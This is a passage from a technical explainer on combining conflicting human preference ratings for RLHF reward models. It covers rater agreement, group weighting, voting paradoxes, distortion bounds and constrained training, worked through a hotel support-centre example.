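These results are compatible with those of Ali and colleagues, because groups can differ on average even when knowing someone's group does little to predict that person's choice. Suppose 20% of the hotel centre's managers and 40% of its workers would choose reply A over reply B. The best guess for anyone in either group is B, so knowing someone's job wouldn't make the guess more accurate.

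A rater's job may still be a better guide to their ratings than age or race, because it affects what they know and whether they have to deal with angry guests. But the research on performance ratings, which did compare people in different positions, found that individual tendencies explained more than half of the variation. The centre therefore can't assume that workers agree with each other or that two of them can represent thirty. It should store a code for each rater as well as their job, so that it can tell whether a set of ratings came from thirty workers or from three who rated a lot.

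A few individuals can also make a task look much easier or harder than it is. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) describes five people labelling political arguments that leave a premise unstated. They all followed the same guidelines, but their agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 between batches, depending mostly on who had labelled them. Three of the five agreed closely with one another, and the other two agreed less with everyone. If only those three had labelled the arguments, the guidelines would have seemed much clearer.

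### What Krippendorff's alpha measures

Counting how often raters agree isn't enough, because people who nearly always give the same answer will often agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is how often two people who rated the same item gave different answers. Expected disagreement is how often two answers would differ if someone shuffled all the ratings among the items.

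Suppose two workers who see the same pair of replies choose differently 24% of the time. If workers choose the refusal 80% of the time overall, two choices drawn at random from all the ratings would differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, and alpha would be 1 − 0.24/0.32 = 0.25. If they instead chose the refusal half the time, random choices would differ 50% of the time, and alpha would be 0.52. The workers agree 76% of the time in both cases, but in the first case much of that agreement arises because most choices favor the refusal.

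Alpha works with any number of raters, even when some of them rated only some of the items. For star ratings, it can also count four stars against five as a smaller disagreement than one against five.

A low alpha is normal when people compare a model's replies. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), raters choosing between replies reached an alpha of 0.25. A similar figure is not a reason for the hotel centre to discard its ratings. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) also point out in *GRASP* that there is no agreed pass mark.

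### Agreement within and between groups

To tell whether managers and workers see refunds differently, the centre needs three figures: agreement among managers, among workers, and between a manager and a worker. An alpha of 0.2 between the two groups is not enough on its own, because managers may agree with one another just as rarely. If the first two figures are 0.6 and 0.5 and the third is 0.2, the groups do seem to differ. If all three are 0.2, the job makes no visible difference, and the centre should look for an unclear question or widely varying tastes.

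Prabhakaran and colleagues turn this comparison into a ratio by dividing a group's internal agreement by its agreement with everyone else. A ratio of 1 means that belonging to the group makes no difference. They calculated it for 104 of the raters of the DICES conversations. White men agreed more with one another (0.218) than with others (0.173), a ratio of 1.26. Asian women agreed less with one another (0.073) than with others (0.134), a ratio of 0.54. Age and gender had no significant effect by themselves.

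A ratio below 1 suggests that the label covers people with different views. If the hotel centre's workers had such a ratio, night staff might be siding with managers while day staff sided with guests. The centre could check this by calculating the figures separately for each shift.

Prabhakaran and colleagues checked whether a ratio might be due to luck by shuffling the demographic labels among the raters many times and recalculating the ratio each time. They kept each person's ratings together, because one person's ratings tend to resemble each other. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled ratios are as extreme as the real one, luck is an unlikely explanation. A centre that tests for differences by job, shift, office and language will probably find a pattern somewhere by chance, so it should choose a few comparisons in advance.

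Averages across many chats can hide a disagreement completely. Suppose workers would give a credit to stranded families but not to guests who claim one every month, while managers would do the reverse to keep regular customers happy. Both groups might then choose the credit in half of all chats. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, demonstrate this effect with simulated comments that men and women judge in opposite ways.

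An overall figure can hide a trained model's errors in the same way. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives the example of two equal groups, one choosing an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still predicts the correct overall rate of 50%. The hotel centre should therefore compare groups on each type of chat before it looks at any total.

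Connecting disagreement to groups of raters takes more raters per chat than most projects use. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos looked for disagreement that no division of the raters into groups could explain. They found it in two datasets with about five raters per comment, but not in two others with about 70 or more. They suspect that small samples sometimes leave out the people whose views would explain the split. The datasets with more raters also contained less disagreement, which may explain part of the difference. They estimate that about 20 raters per comment are enough to connect disagreement to groups reliably.

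The centre doesn't have the resources to collect 20 ratings for every chat, but it could do so for 50 chats. It would learn more about who disagrees with whom from those 1,000 ratings than from one rating each for 1,000 chats, although the wider collection would probably be more useful for training.

### A gap of 60 points

Suppose the hotel centre collects 2,000 ratings that compare a goodwill credit (A) with a refusal (B) in a range of refund chats.

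| Group | Ratings | Ratings that prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 100 | 20% |
| Workers | 300 | 40% |
| Guests | 1,600 | 80% |

The gap between guests and managers is 60 percentage points. Some of it could be luck, because another 100 ratings by managers wouldn't produce exactly 20% again. If all the ratings are independent, the standard error, which describes the typical size of that luck, is:

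√(0.2 × 0.8/100 + 0.8 × 0.2/1,600) = 0.041

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 52 to 68 points. If the centre repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true gap.

The managers' ratings are probably not independent, though. Suppose each guest rated once, but ten managers gave ten ratings each. Each manager's tastes would affect all ten of their ratings, and the within-rater correlation measures how alike that makes them. It is 0 if one manager's ratings are no more alike than those of different managers, and 1 if each manager always gives the same answer. With a correlation of 0.3, the managers' 100 ratings carry only as much information as 100/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 27, independent ratings. The interval then widens to about 45 to 75 points, which is still a little too narrow because there are only ten managers.

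Guests and managers still clearly differ. The 20-point gap between workers and managers is much less certain. Its interval would run from about 10 to 30 points if every rating were independent, but from about 2 to 38 if thirty workers gave ten ratings each, with the same correlation of 0.3. In the second case, the centre could not tell whether workers and managers were far apart or almost in agreement.

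Ratings from the same ten managers would never be equivalent to more than 10/0.3, or about 33, independent ratings, however many they gave. Twenty managers giving five ratings each would provide the equivalent of about 45 without any extra rating work. A small centre may not have twenty managers, and would then have to accept the wide interval. These calculations can't correct for guests who chose not to rate.

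Two groups can have a large gap in these percentages and still agree about which guests are most deserving. If managers and guests ranked the chats in the same order, but managers granted credits to the top fifth and guests to the top four-fifths, they would make different choices in 60% of chats. If each group's choices were shuffled among the chats, they would differ in 68%, so alpha between the groups would be only 1 − 0.60/0.68, or 0.12. An alpha that low would suggest that the groups agree on almost nothing, but asking both to rank a few chats would show that they disagree only about where to draw the line.

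### Four possible causes

A gap between groups that is too large to be chance could have several causes, each needing a different remedy. Before concluding that the groups want different things, the centre should check whether they judged the same cases, answered the same question and had the same information. It should check in that order, because a problem at an early stage can make the later comparisons meaningless.

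The entire gap can arise because guests and managers rated different cases. Suppose both groups would prefer the credit in 90% of chats about cancelled flights and in 10% of chats in which the guest changed their mind. If cancelled flights make up seven-eighths of the chats guests rate but only one-eighth of those managers rate, guests will prefer the credit 80% of the time and managers 20%. The groups will differ by 60 percentage points even though they agree about both kinds of chat.

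This is a real risk because guests rate their own chats, while managers usually review a selection, perhaps one with many complaints. Kirk and colleagues had a similar problem because their participants chose what to talk about. They compared people who had asked nearly the same question and found that differences in preference remained. The centre can avoid the problem by having every group rate the same chats, with guests' personal details removed. For ratings it already has, it can at least compare the groups within each type of chat.

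If the gap remains, the groups may have read the question differently, especially if it used a vague word such as "better". Before collecting more ratings, the centre could ask five people from each group to explain the question in their own words. It could also have the groups rate a few chats with an obvious answer, such as one in which a reply gives the wrong guest's booking details. If many people in one group get these wrong, the instructions are probably at fault. To fix the problem, the centre can rewrite the question, or split it if the groups were answering two different questions, and then collect the ratings again.

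Some of the apparent misreading will be carelessness. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. These are better reasons to remove a rater than disagreement with the majority. But a manager who rejects every credit may be conscientiously applying a policy, so someone should ask the manager before deleting the ratings.

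Clear wording doesn't guarantee agreement. Ali and colleagues defined every quality they asked about, and their raters still differed on most replies. The next step is to check whether everyone had the same information. Managers may not know that a particular hotel nearly always agrees to a refund when a worker rings, and guests may not know that the booking site itself would have to pay for the credit.

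To test this, the centre could give a random half of each group the missing facts and have both halves rate the same chats again. The other half serves as a control, because people sometimes change their answers just from thinking about a case for longer. If only the informed managers' ratings move towards the guests' ratings, lack of information explains part of the gap. The remedy is to show the facts on the rating screen, or to put that question only to people who already know them. Workers and managers should choose the facts together, since a screen that shows the cost of a credit but not the cost of losing a customer would push everyone towards the refusal.

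When people have rated the same chats, understood the question and seen the same facts, any large remaining gap between the groups probably reflects a difference in what they want. The centre can check by asking people what would change their minds. A manager who would accept credits if they cost half as much has given the centre a condition to investigate. A guest who says that nobody should lose money because an airline cancelled a flight is stating a principle that more facts about hotel refunds are unlikely to change.

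When the conflict is real, someone has to decide, using a rule that the centre chose before it saw the ratings. Whoever decides should see how many people in each group held each view. Otherwise they may hear that "the workers" oppose credits when 12 of the 30 would have given one.

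## Combining all ratings into one reward

If the hotel centre trains on its 2,000 ratings of a goodwill credit (A) and a refusal (B) as a single pool, in which every rating counts the same, the share that favours A is:

(100 × 0.2 + 300 × 0.4 + 1,600 × 0.8) / 2,000 = 0.71

If we assume for simplicity that all the ratings concern the same kind of chat, the Bradley-Terry formula fits them best when A's reward is higher than B's by ln(0.71/0.29), or about 0.90.

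Guests supplied four-fifths of the ratings, so they determine which response wins. Even if every manager and worker had always chosen the refusal, A would have won 64% of the comparisons.

The centre could instead count each group equally:

(0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.467

The reward gap becomes ln(0.467/0.533), or about −0.13, so the refusal now scores higher, even though nobody has changed any ratings.

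To set the groups' influence, an engineer multiplies each rating's contribution to training by w_g/n_g, where w_g is the total weight of group g and n_g is the number of ratings it supplied. If each group has a weight of one-third, a manager's rating counts three times as much as a worker's and 16 times as much as a guest's.

That makes the result depend heavily on a few people. If the ratings came from ten managers and thirty workers, with the within-rater correlation of 0.3 assumed earlier, a 95% interval for the equally weighted share would run from about 40% to 53%, so the centre could not be sure that the groups, counted equally, prefer the refusal.

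### How training enlarges a majority

RLHF turns the rewards into behaviour according to the formula introduced earlier, in which ∝ means "is proportional to":

trained probability ∝ starting probability × exp(r/β)

Here r is the reply's reward and β sets the drift penalty. If A and B start out equally likely and β is 0.5, a reward gap of 0.90 multiplies the odds of A by about 6, so the assistant gives the credit 86% of the time. When the groups are weighted equally, it gives the credit 43% of the time.

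| β | Credit given, one pool | Credit given, groups weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 43% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 21% |

When β is 1 and the starting odds are even, the assistant gives the credit exactly as often as raters chose it. Any β below 1 exaggerates the majority, because training raises the average reward, which is highest when the assistant always gives the higher-scoring reply. At 0.1, the 29% of ratings that favoured the refusal have almost no visible effect. Ali and colleagues cite earlier work that calls the extreme case "preference collapse".

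The model's starting habits can hide this. If workers' old chats had taught it to offer a credit 10% of the time, training on the pooled ratings with β at 0.5 would raise that to 40%. The model would still refuse more often than not, even though 71% of the ratings were against refusing.

Amplifying the majority's preference can be reasonable. If 71% of raters favored a credit and the assistant matched that share, it would give a credit to 71 of 100 guests with identical problems and refuse the other 29 at random, which would be hard to explain to those refused. A consistent policy is fairer to guests, but it also makes mistakes in weighting the ratings more harmful.

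### Defending a choice of weights

The simplest way to justify a weighting is by headcount, which gives every person affected the same say. The single pool doesn't do this, because a worker who rated ten chats counted ten times. If each rater counted once, guests would have about 98% of the weight and A's share would rise to 79%. Headcount suits a question such as whether an apology sounds sincere, since each guest reads it once and their reactions matter equally. It suits questions about credits less well, because guests would be voting on money that isn't theirs.

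Stake is a better reason to give a group more weight when the consequences fall unevenly. A guest deals with one refund, while a worker may take over angry chats all day. But people can exaggerate their stake, and managers and workers would each say theirs was the largest. Knowledge is easier to test, but it justifies more weight only on the questions a group knows about. Accountability favours managers, who answer for the refund budget, but it would be a poor reason to give them more weight on handovers, which they don't have to take.

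These grounds won't produce an exact number, but the centre may not need one. Writing m, k and c for the weights of managers, workers and customers, which sum to one, the credit wins if:

0.2m + 0.4k + 0.8c > 0.5

If guests have more than half the weight, A wins however managers and workers split the rest. If guests have less than a quarter, B wins. The split between managers and workers affects the winner only between those limits. People who disagree about whether guests deserve 55% or 65% might still agree that guests deserve more than half.

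The centre should do that calculation as a check, after it has set the weights. Otherwise whoever sees the ratings first can pick the weights that give the answer they want. Bachmann and colleagues list training objectives among the decisions that need collective input, because those objectives involve trade-offs between goals such as accuracy, fairness and cost. Group weights are part of the objective, even if they are only three numbers in an engineer's settings file. The participants in the food-donation project set their own weights.

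Wu and Bodhwani point out that a weighted sum of group shares works only if everyone belongs to exactly one group. For example, a manager who takes refund chats two days a week should not count once as a manager and again as a worker.

### How a reply nobody wants can decide the winner

The reward follows the weighted majority when there are two replies, but it may not when there are three or more, because each reply gets only one score and the scores have to fit every pair at once.

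Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which ranking results. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but that the reward model can't see, such as who the rater was or which question they had in mind. When there is hidden context, they proved, standard training ranks replies by a voting score called the Borda count:

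Borda count of a reply = its average share of wins against the other replies

The proof assumes unlimited ratings, pairs drawn evenly from all possible pairs, and a reward model that can give any reply any score. No workplace meets these conditions exactly, so the theorem describes a tendency. In a small simulation, the learned rewards followed the Borda count closely.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a simple example of what this can lead to. Two people rank three colours as red, green, blue, and three people rank them as blue, red, green. When all five people compare each pair of colours, red wins seven of its ten votes, blue six and green two, so training would favour red even though three of the five people put blue first.

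Green is nobody's favourite, but including it changes which colour wins. If the five people compared only red and blue, blue would win by three to two. At the hotel centre, an engineer who adds a clumsy fourth reply to the comparisons could change whether the credit or the refusal scores higher. The people who choose which replies to compare therefore influence the reward, even if they never rate anything.

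The Borda count's choice of red also has an advantage, since nobody ranks red last and two people rank blue last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this tendency to favour compromise may partly explain why chatbots can feel like "the safe average". A support centre might well want replies that few people hate, but it should know that its training method favours them.

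The count is harder to defend when a minority has much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps American school pupils apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from poorer families. Training on users' ratings therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Suppose that mentioning it takes one point of benefit from each of 80 users, who find it annoying, and gives 50 points to each of the other 20. Mentioning the grant would add 920 points overall but lose 80% of the comparisons. They also proved that no method can always recover average benefit from such comparisons alone, because a rating records which reply someone chose but not how much the choice mattered to them.

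Hidden context can also arise when raters answer different questions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public set of ratings in which some raters chose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Ratings used for training | Harmful reply scored higher | Correct on which ordinary reply was more helpful |
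|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model did slightly worse on helpfulness and much worse on safety. The hotel centre may have a similar problem if it pools guests' ratings of tone with managers' ratings of policy, because a reply that breaks a rule could still score well if it is pleasant enough.

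Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models that give each reply a range of possible scores instead of one number. The ranges were wider for the combined ratings than for either part, although the training data didn't indicate that the ratings answered two different questions. When the researchers judged replies by the low end of the range, one such model ranked the harmful reply higher 13.4% of the time, down from 32.1%, and was just as accurate about helpfulness. A centre that failed to record who answered which question could use this method to find replies to review.

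### When the groups' rankings form a circle

Suppose the hotel centre adds the handover (C), and that everyone in a group ranks the three replies in the same way:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | B, refuse | A, credit | C, hand over |
| Workers | C, hand over | B, refuse | A, credit |
| Customers | A, credit | C, hand over | B, refuse |

Managers and workers prefer reply B to reply A. Managers and customers prefer A to C. Workers and customers prefer C to B. This creates a voting cycle, or Condorcet cycle, in which each group has a sensible ranking but, whichever reply is chosen, two of the three groups prefer another.

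If the centre decides by successive votes, whoever sets the order of voting can choose the winner. C wins if the first vote is between A and B, B wins if it is between A and C, and A wins if it is between B and C.

A reward model can't represent the cycle. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) explain why with a similar example in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. If the groups have equal weight, the winning reply in each pair gets two-thirds of the votes, so its reward should be ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than the loser's. The three gaps around the cycle should then add up to 2.08. But the model gives each reply one fixed reward, and the gaps around a cycle of fixed numbers always add up to zero. The model fits the votes best by giving all three replies the same reward.

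The policy formula then leaves the starting probabilities unchanged. The centre would have collected thousands of ratings, but the assistant would still handle refunds as it did before, probably as workers' old chats had taught it. An engineer might conclude that raters had no strong views.

Unequal weights can hide the cycle. Guests have 80% of the ratings in the single pool, so the reward model would learn their ranking, even though managers and workers would still have the same objections.

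A more detailed reward model won't necessarily help. Dong and colleagues separated two sources of error: treating different replies as the same, and fitting preferences that no single set of scores can represent. In tests on data about jokes, sushi and chatbot replies, the first error fell and the second rose as the model distinguished more finely between items. The total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee a model will reach. They proved a similar result for DPO, so skipping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

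*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) notes that a cycle among some replies doesn't prevent another reply from beating them all. At the hotel centre, such a reply might offer to ask the hotel to waive its fee, with an automatic message to the guest and no work for the staff. If the centre finds a cycle, it should ask people to write a fourth reply before it debates weights.

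### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can avoid all such trouble. His theorem concerns rules that turn several people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. It shows that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent group ranking whatever rankings people submit.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
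- The group's order of two options depends only on how people order those two.
- No single person's ranking always becomes the group's.

The Borda count fails only the third condition, since the choice between red and blue depended on green. Majority voting on each pair meets the third but fails the first, because it can produce a cycle. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies the theorem to RLHF and adds a related one by the economist Amartya Sen. Sen's theorem shows that no rule can always respect unanimous preferences and also let two people each decide a matter of their own. A centre that lets workers decide on handovers and guests decide how it contacts them could, in an unlucky case, end up with a combination that everyone dislikes.

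Under both theorems, some methods can still be better than others, and asking people can still be useful. Arrow's theorem means that a rule must fail for some possible set of rankings, but not necessarily for the rankings a particular centre collects. It doesn't apply to a choice between two replies, where a majority vote meets all four conditions if the number of voters is odd, so that there are no ties. It also applies only to rankings, so a centre could avoid it by measuring how much each outcome matters to each person on a scale that means the same for everyone. Such a scale is hard to create, because one guest may give four stars where another, equally satisfied, gives two.

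The theorem also no longer applies when people's preferences follow a common pattern. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, lists "single-peaked" preferences as one way to avoid it. The hotel replies can be ordered from strict to generous: refuse, hand over, credit. Preferences are single-peaked if everyone has a favourite point on this line and likes replies less the further they are from it on either side. Workers and customers in the example fit this pattern. Managers don't, because they rank the credit at the generous end above the handover in the middle, perhaps because a handover takes up staff time.

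If managers changed only that and ranked the replies B, C, A, the cycle would disappear. The handover would beat the refusal with votes from workers and customers, and beat the credit with votes from managers and workers. The centre could therefore look into why managers dislike handovers so much, since making handovers quicker might do more to end the dispute than a better voting rule.

### When training rejects a unanimous choice

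*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) argues that elections and model training differ in ways that affect what these theorems mean. For example, voters in an election see every candidate, while a reward model has to score replies that nobody has rated. It predicts those scores from features of the text, which introduces a source of error that elections don't have.

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that standard reward training can violate two basic requirements, or axioms, when the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of a reply's features. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one reply to another, the preferred reply gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the reward model can express a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of replies, training produces that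 ranking.

Their counterexample is easier to follow with hotel labels. Suppose the model scores replies only on generosity and clarity. A majority of raters value both equally, while the rest dislike generosity and don't care about clarity. They compare three replies:

| Reply | Generosity | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 2 | 1 |
| Half credit | 1 | 1 |
| Muddled refusal | 0 | 0 |

The majority ranks them from top to bottom and the minority ranks them in exactly the opposite order, so the best fit spaces the three rewards evenly. The generosity scores alone (2, 1, 0) already give that even spacing, so training gives clarity a weight of zero.

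Adding a near-copy of each reply hardly changes the fit. The copy of the refusal is very slightly less generous than the original, but its gain in clarity is twice its loss in generosity. Both groups prefer the copy, the majority because the extra clarity outweighs the lost generosity and the minority because it is less generous. The reward model still gives the copy a lower score because it scores only generosity. Its capacity has gone to fitting the raters' large disagreement about credits, so it has none left to learn from the small point on which they all agree.

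Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found a wrong value in the published proof, but it can be corrected and the result stands. A more serious objection is that real reward models are far more flexible than a weighted sum of two features. If the model could give every reply any score, standard training would respect unanimous preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, studied models between these extremes and proved that unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for simple neural networks of any fixed width above one if the size of their internal numbers is limited. These are worst cases, built to make training fail, and they don't show how often a deployer would encounter such failures.

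Hollender and Kraiczy also note that many raters will seldom all agree, so the failure matters more when the "voters" are a handful of principles. A rubric's criteria are such principles, so if the hotel centre has a model compare replies separately for accuracy, policy and clarity, then trains one reward model on all the comparisons, a reply that wins on all three could in principle get the lower score. The centre can test for this by taking pairs of replies on which every check agrees and counting how often the reward model ranks them the other way.

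Researchers have proposed several repairs:

- Ge and colleagues rank replies by how many others each one beats by a majority, and keep as close to that order as the reward model can express without overruling a unanimous choice. This meets both axioms, provided that the model could also express each rater's own ranking.
- Hollender and Kraiczy change the data instead of the rule. With a linear reward and comparisons spread evenly over every kind of difference between replies, standard training respects unanimity, under some further assumptions. It can still overrule majorities.
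- Nasipuri and colleagues penalise the reward model for each unanimous or majority preference it gets wrong. If there is a cycle, they drop enough majority preferences to break it, but never a unanimous one. On a real set of ratings, their method broke about 16% fewer of these preferences than standard training.

A reduction of 16% is modest. Ge's and Nasipuri's methods also require knowing how several people would rate the same pair, while Hollender and Kraiczy's requires control over which pairs people compare. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked why RLHF works so well in practice if it breaks such basic rules. According to Dong and colleagues, Xiao's team proved that RLHF does respect majorities when a single person labels each comparison. Developers collect much of their data this way, including InstructGPT's. The result helps the hotel centre little,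 because one worker's choice may not match that of most workers, let alone most managers.

### How much value pooling can lose

A method can break an axiom without doing much harm. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the harm directly. They assumed that each reply has a value between 0 and 1 for each user, and defined distortion as:

distortion = best achievable average value ÷ average value the trained model achieves

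Distortion measures how much value users could lose in the worst case, across all possible groups of users. A distortion of 1 means they lose nothing, and a distortion of 2 means they could get only half the value they might have had.

The result depends on how reliably people choose the reply they value more. In the model used by Gölz and colleagues, a number s sets this. When s is 1, someone who values one reply at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one 73% of the time. When s is 5, they do so more than 99% of the time. If each user supplies one comparison, no method that gives everyone the same treatment can guarantee a distortion below:

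(s/2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

The worst case is 1.08 when s is 1 and 2.53 when s is 5, so it gets worse as raters become more reliable. Raters who sometimes make mistakes make fewer when they care a lot, so their ratings partly reflect how strongly they feel. That information is lost if raters never make mistakes, because a mild preference then looks the same as a strong one.

Suppose one guest in five is stranded and values a handover at 1 and a refusal at 0. The other four would have to wait for a colleague they don't need, so they value the refusal at 0.1 and the handover at 0. With s at 5, nearly all the stranded guests choose the handover, and so do 38% of the others. The pooled ratings split almost evenly, so the reward model gives the two replies nearly the same reward, even though the handover is worth 0.2 on average and the refusal 0.08.

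Standard RLHF can have more distortion than the minimum. Without a drift penalty, its worst-case distortion at s = 5 is between 2.53 and 6.4. With a limit on drift, the worst case can grow exponentially with s, and for some ways of choosing pairs it has no upper limit. DPO has the same weaknesses.

The problem arises because the replies people compare differ from those the assistant can give. Suppose most of the hotel centre's comparisons involve the handover, but there are so few staff at night that the starting model almost never hands over. The rewards for the credit and the refusal then depend mainly on how raters judged each against the handover. But the assistant has to choose between the credit and the refusal, which raters seldom compared directly.

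Gölz and colleagues found that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, always achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mixture of replies that no other permitted mixture would beat in head-to-head comparisons, rather than scoring each reply. In the cycle among managers, workers and customers, with no limit on drift, it would give each of the three replies a third of the time. This treats the groups equally, but a guest's refund would depend on a random draw.

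A direct response, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, is more favourable to RLHF. It finds that RLHF can produce a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one if the compared replies come from the same distribution as the starting model's own output. If they don't, some loss is unavoidable, but it stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. The hotel centre should therefore have people compare replies that its current assistant writes, instead of reusing pairs from an old chatbot. This still couldn't help the stranded guests, because the pooled ratings contain almost no sign that they need the handover more.

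Knowing who the raters are would help. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a method that learns from one comparison per user but can treat groups of users differently. It extends the best possible guarantee to every group at once, even if the groups overlap. When people in a group share a favourite, the distortion for that group can approach 1. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning.

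At the hotel centre, this could separate guests whose flights were cancelled from those who changed their minds. It wouldn't resolve a conflict between guests and managers, because a guest and a manager can't receive different replies.

### When one pool is good enough

Pooling ratings makes sense when raters are trying to judge the same thing and their disagreements are mostly errors, because those errors tend to cancel out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard training then ranks replies by their true average value, as long as the errors are independent and follow the same pattern for every reply. Ge and colleagues also accept the usual method when raters are estimating a common truth, but they object to using it when people have legitimate differences in values or priorities.

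Random errors in the rankings are also unlikely to reverse a clear result, though they can more easily reverse a close one. Procaccia presents a theorem that if two options have well-separated Borda counts, such errors will probably not swap them.

When the groups agree, weighting them wastes data. If managers, workers and guests would all choose the credit equally often, a single pool would make full use of all 2,000 ratings. Giving each group a third of the weight makes them only as informative as about 645 equally weighted ratings, because a third of the weight falls on just 100 ratings from managers.

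However, collecting more ratings only cancels out random error. If managers consistently mark handovers down, more of their ratings won't remove that error. The 60-point gap between guests and managers over credits is too wide to be random.

The centre can easily check whether its choice of weights matters by calculating the pooled share and the equally weighted share from the same ratings for each type of chat. For cancelled flights, both may favour the credit, in which case the weights will affect only how often the assistant offers it. For guests who changed their minds, the two shares may fall on opposite sides of 50%. If they do, managers, workers and guests should focus on those chats.

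## Rules that keep the groups' judgments separate

Pooling combines guests' and managers' ratings into a single reward for each reply, so the hotel centre can't tell whether a reply scored well because it followed the refund policy or because it was generous. The centre could instead train a separate reward model for each group and then decide how the rewards should interact. It could also pause the ratings and ask the groups to write a rule together.

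### Limits and vetoes

Some breaches of policy are too serious for a guest's satisfaction to make up for. In that case the centre can treat guests' ratings as the goal and managers' ratings as a limit:

maximise: average guest reward − β × drift from the starting model

on condition that: average manager reward ≥ a chosen minimum

Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, show that the best assistant under such a limit has a familiar form:

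trained probability ∝ starting probability × exp((r_guests + λ × r_managers)/β)

Here λ (lambda) is the weight on managers' reward, which training adjusts automatically. It rises while the assistant breaks the limit and falls when the assistant meets the limit with room to spare. If the assistant would meet the limit without this weight, λ is zero and managers' ratings have no effect.

In the centre's 2,000 ratings, guests favour the credit (A) over the refusal (B) 80% of the time, and managers do so 20% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, A's reward is therefore 1.39 higher than B's for guests and 1.39 lower for managers. If the two replies start out equally likely and β is 0.5, training on guests' ratings alone leads to a credit in 94% of chats. If the managers' minimum allows credits in at most a quarter of chats, training meets it when λ reaches about 1.4, a number that an engineer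 setting weights by hand would have had to guess.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied this idea to a language model. Crowdworkers compared replies once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also marked each reply as safe or unsafe. The team maximised predicted helpfulness while limiting average predicted harm. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful replies to test questions had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges found that the model had become more helpful. From the second round on, the researchers added questions designed to provoke harmful answers, which probably explains part of the improvement. But they also tried seven fixed weights, all of which gave a worse balance between helpfulness and harm.

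The same crowdworkers judged both qualities, so the experiment tested a limit between two questions rather than two groups of people. Latham and Moharrami's own experiment used similar public data. It changed only the probabilities of existing replies and used the same estimated rewards to set and check the limit.

Limits like these apply to averages, so the guarantee doesn't cover each request or reply, as Latham and Moharrami point out. The assistant could satisfy managers in a thousand chats and still promise one guest a refund that the company can't pay. For anything that must never happen, the centre needs a block outside training, like the one in Amazon's returns software. Even the average may exceed the limit in use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee how likely a trained model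 is to stay within its limit, and proposes a version that does.

A minimum also needs a meaningful zero. Comparisons show only the differences between rewards, so a fixed minimum could pass every reply or none, depending on where the scale starts. Dai and colleagues used the safe and unsafe marks to set zero at the boundary between safe and unsafe replies. The hotel centre's managers could similarly mark replies as "allowed" or "not allowed". Alternatively, the centre could require managers' average reward to stay at or above its level under the current assistant.

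Several limits may be impossible to meet together. If managers cap credits at 25% of chats, workers cap handovers at 25% and guests' representatives cap refusals at 40%, the caps add up to only 90% of chats. The centre should check for this before it trains anything.

Cost is another obstacle for a small deployer. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF involves training a reward model, a harm model and the assistant itself. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method that leaves the assistant unchanged and applies the trade-off as the assistant writes, which should make a limit easier to revise.

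Whoever sets a limit takes priority over everyone else. Guests get the best assistant that managers will allow, and if the minimum is strict enough, guests' ratings hardly matter. The centre should therefore reserve limits for things like legal duties, factual accuracy and the number of handovers that staff can handle, and not set one just because a manager generally dislikes credits.

### Protecting the worst-off group

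If no group has a claim to priority, the centre can try to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible:

maximise: the smallest of the average manager, worker and guest rewards

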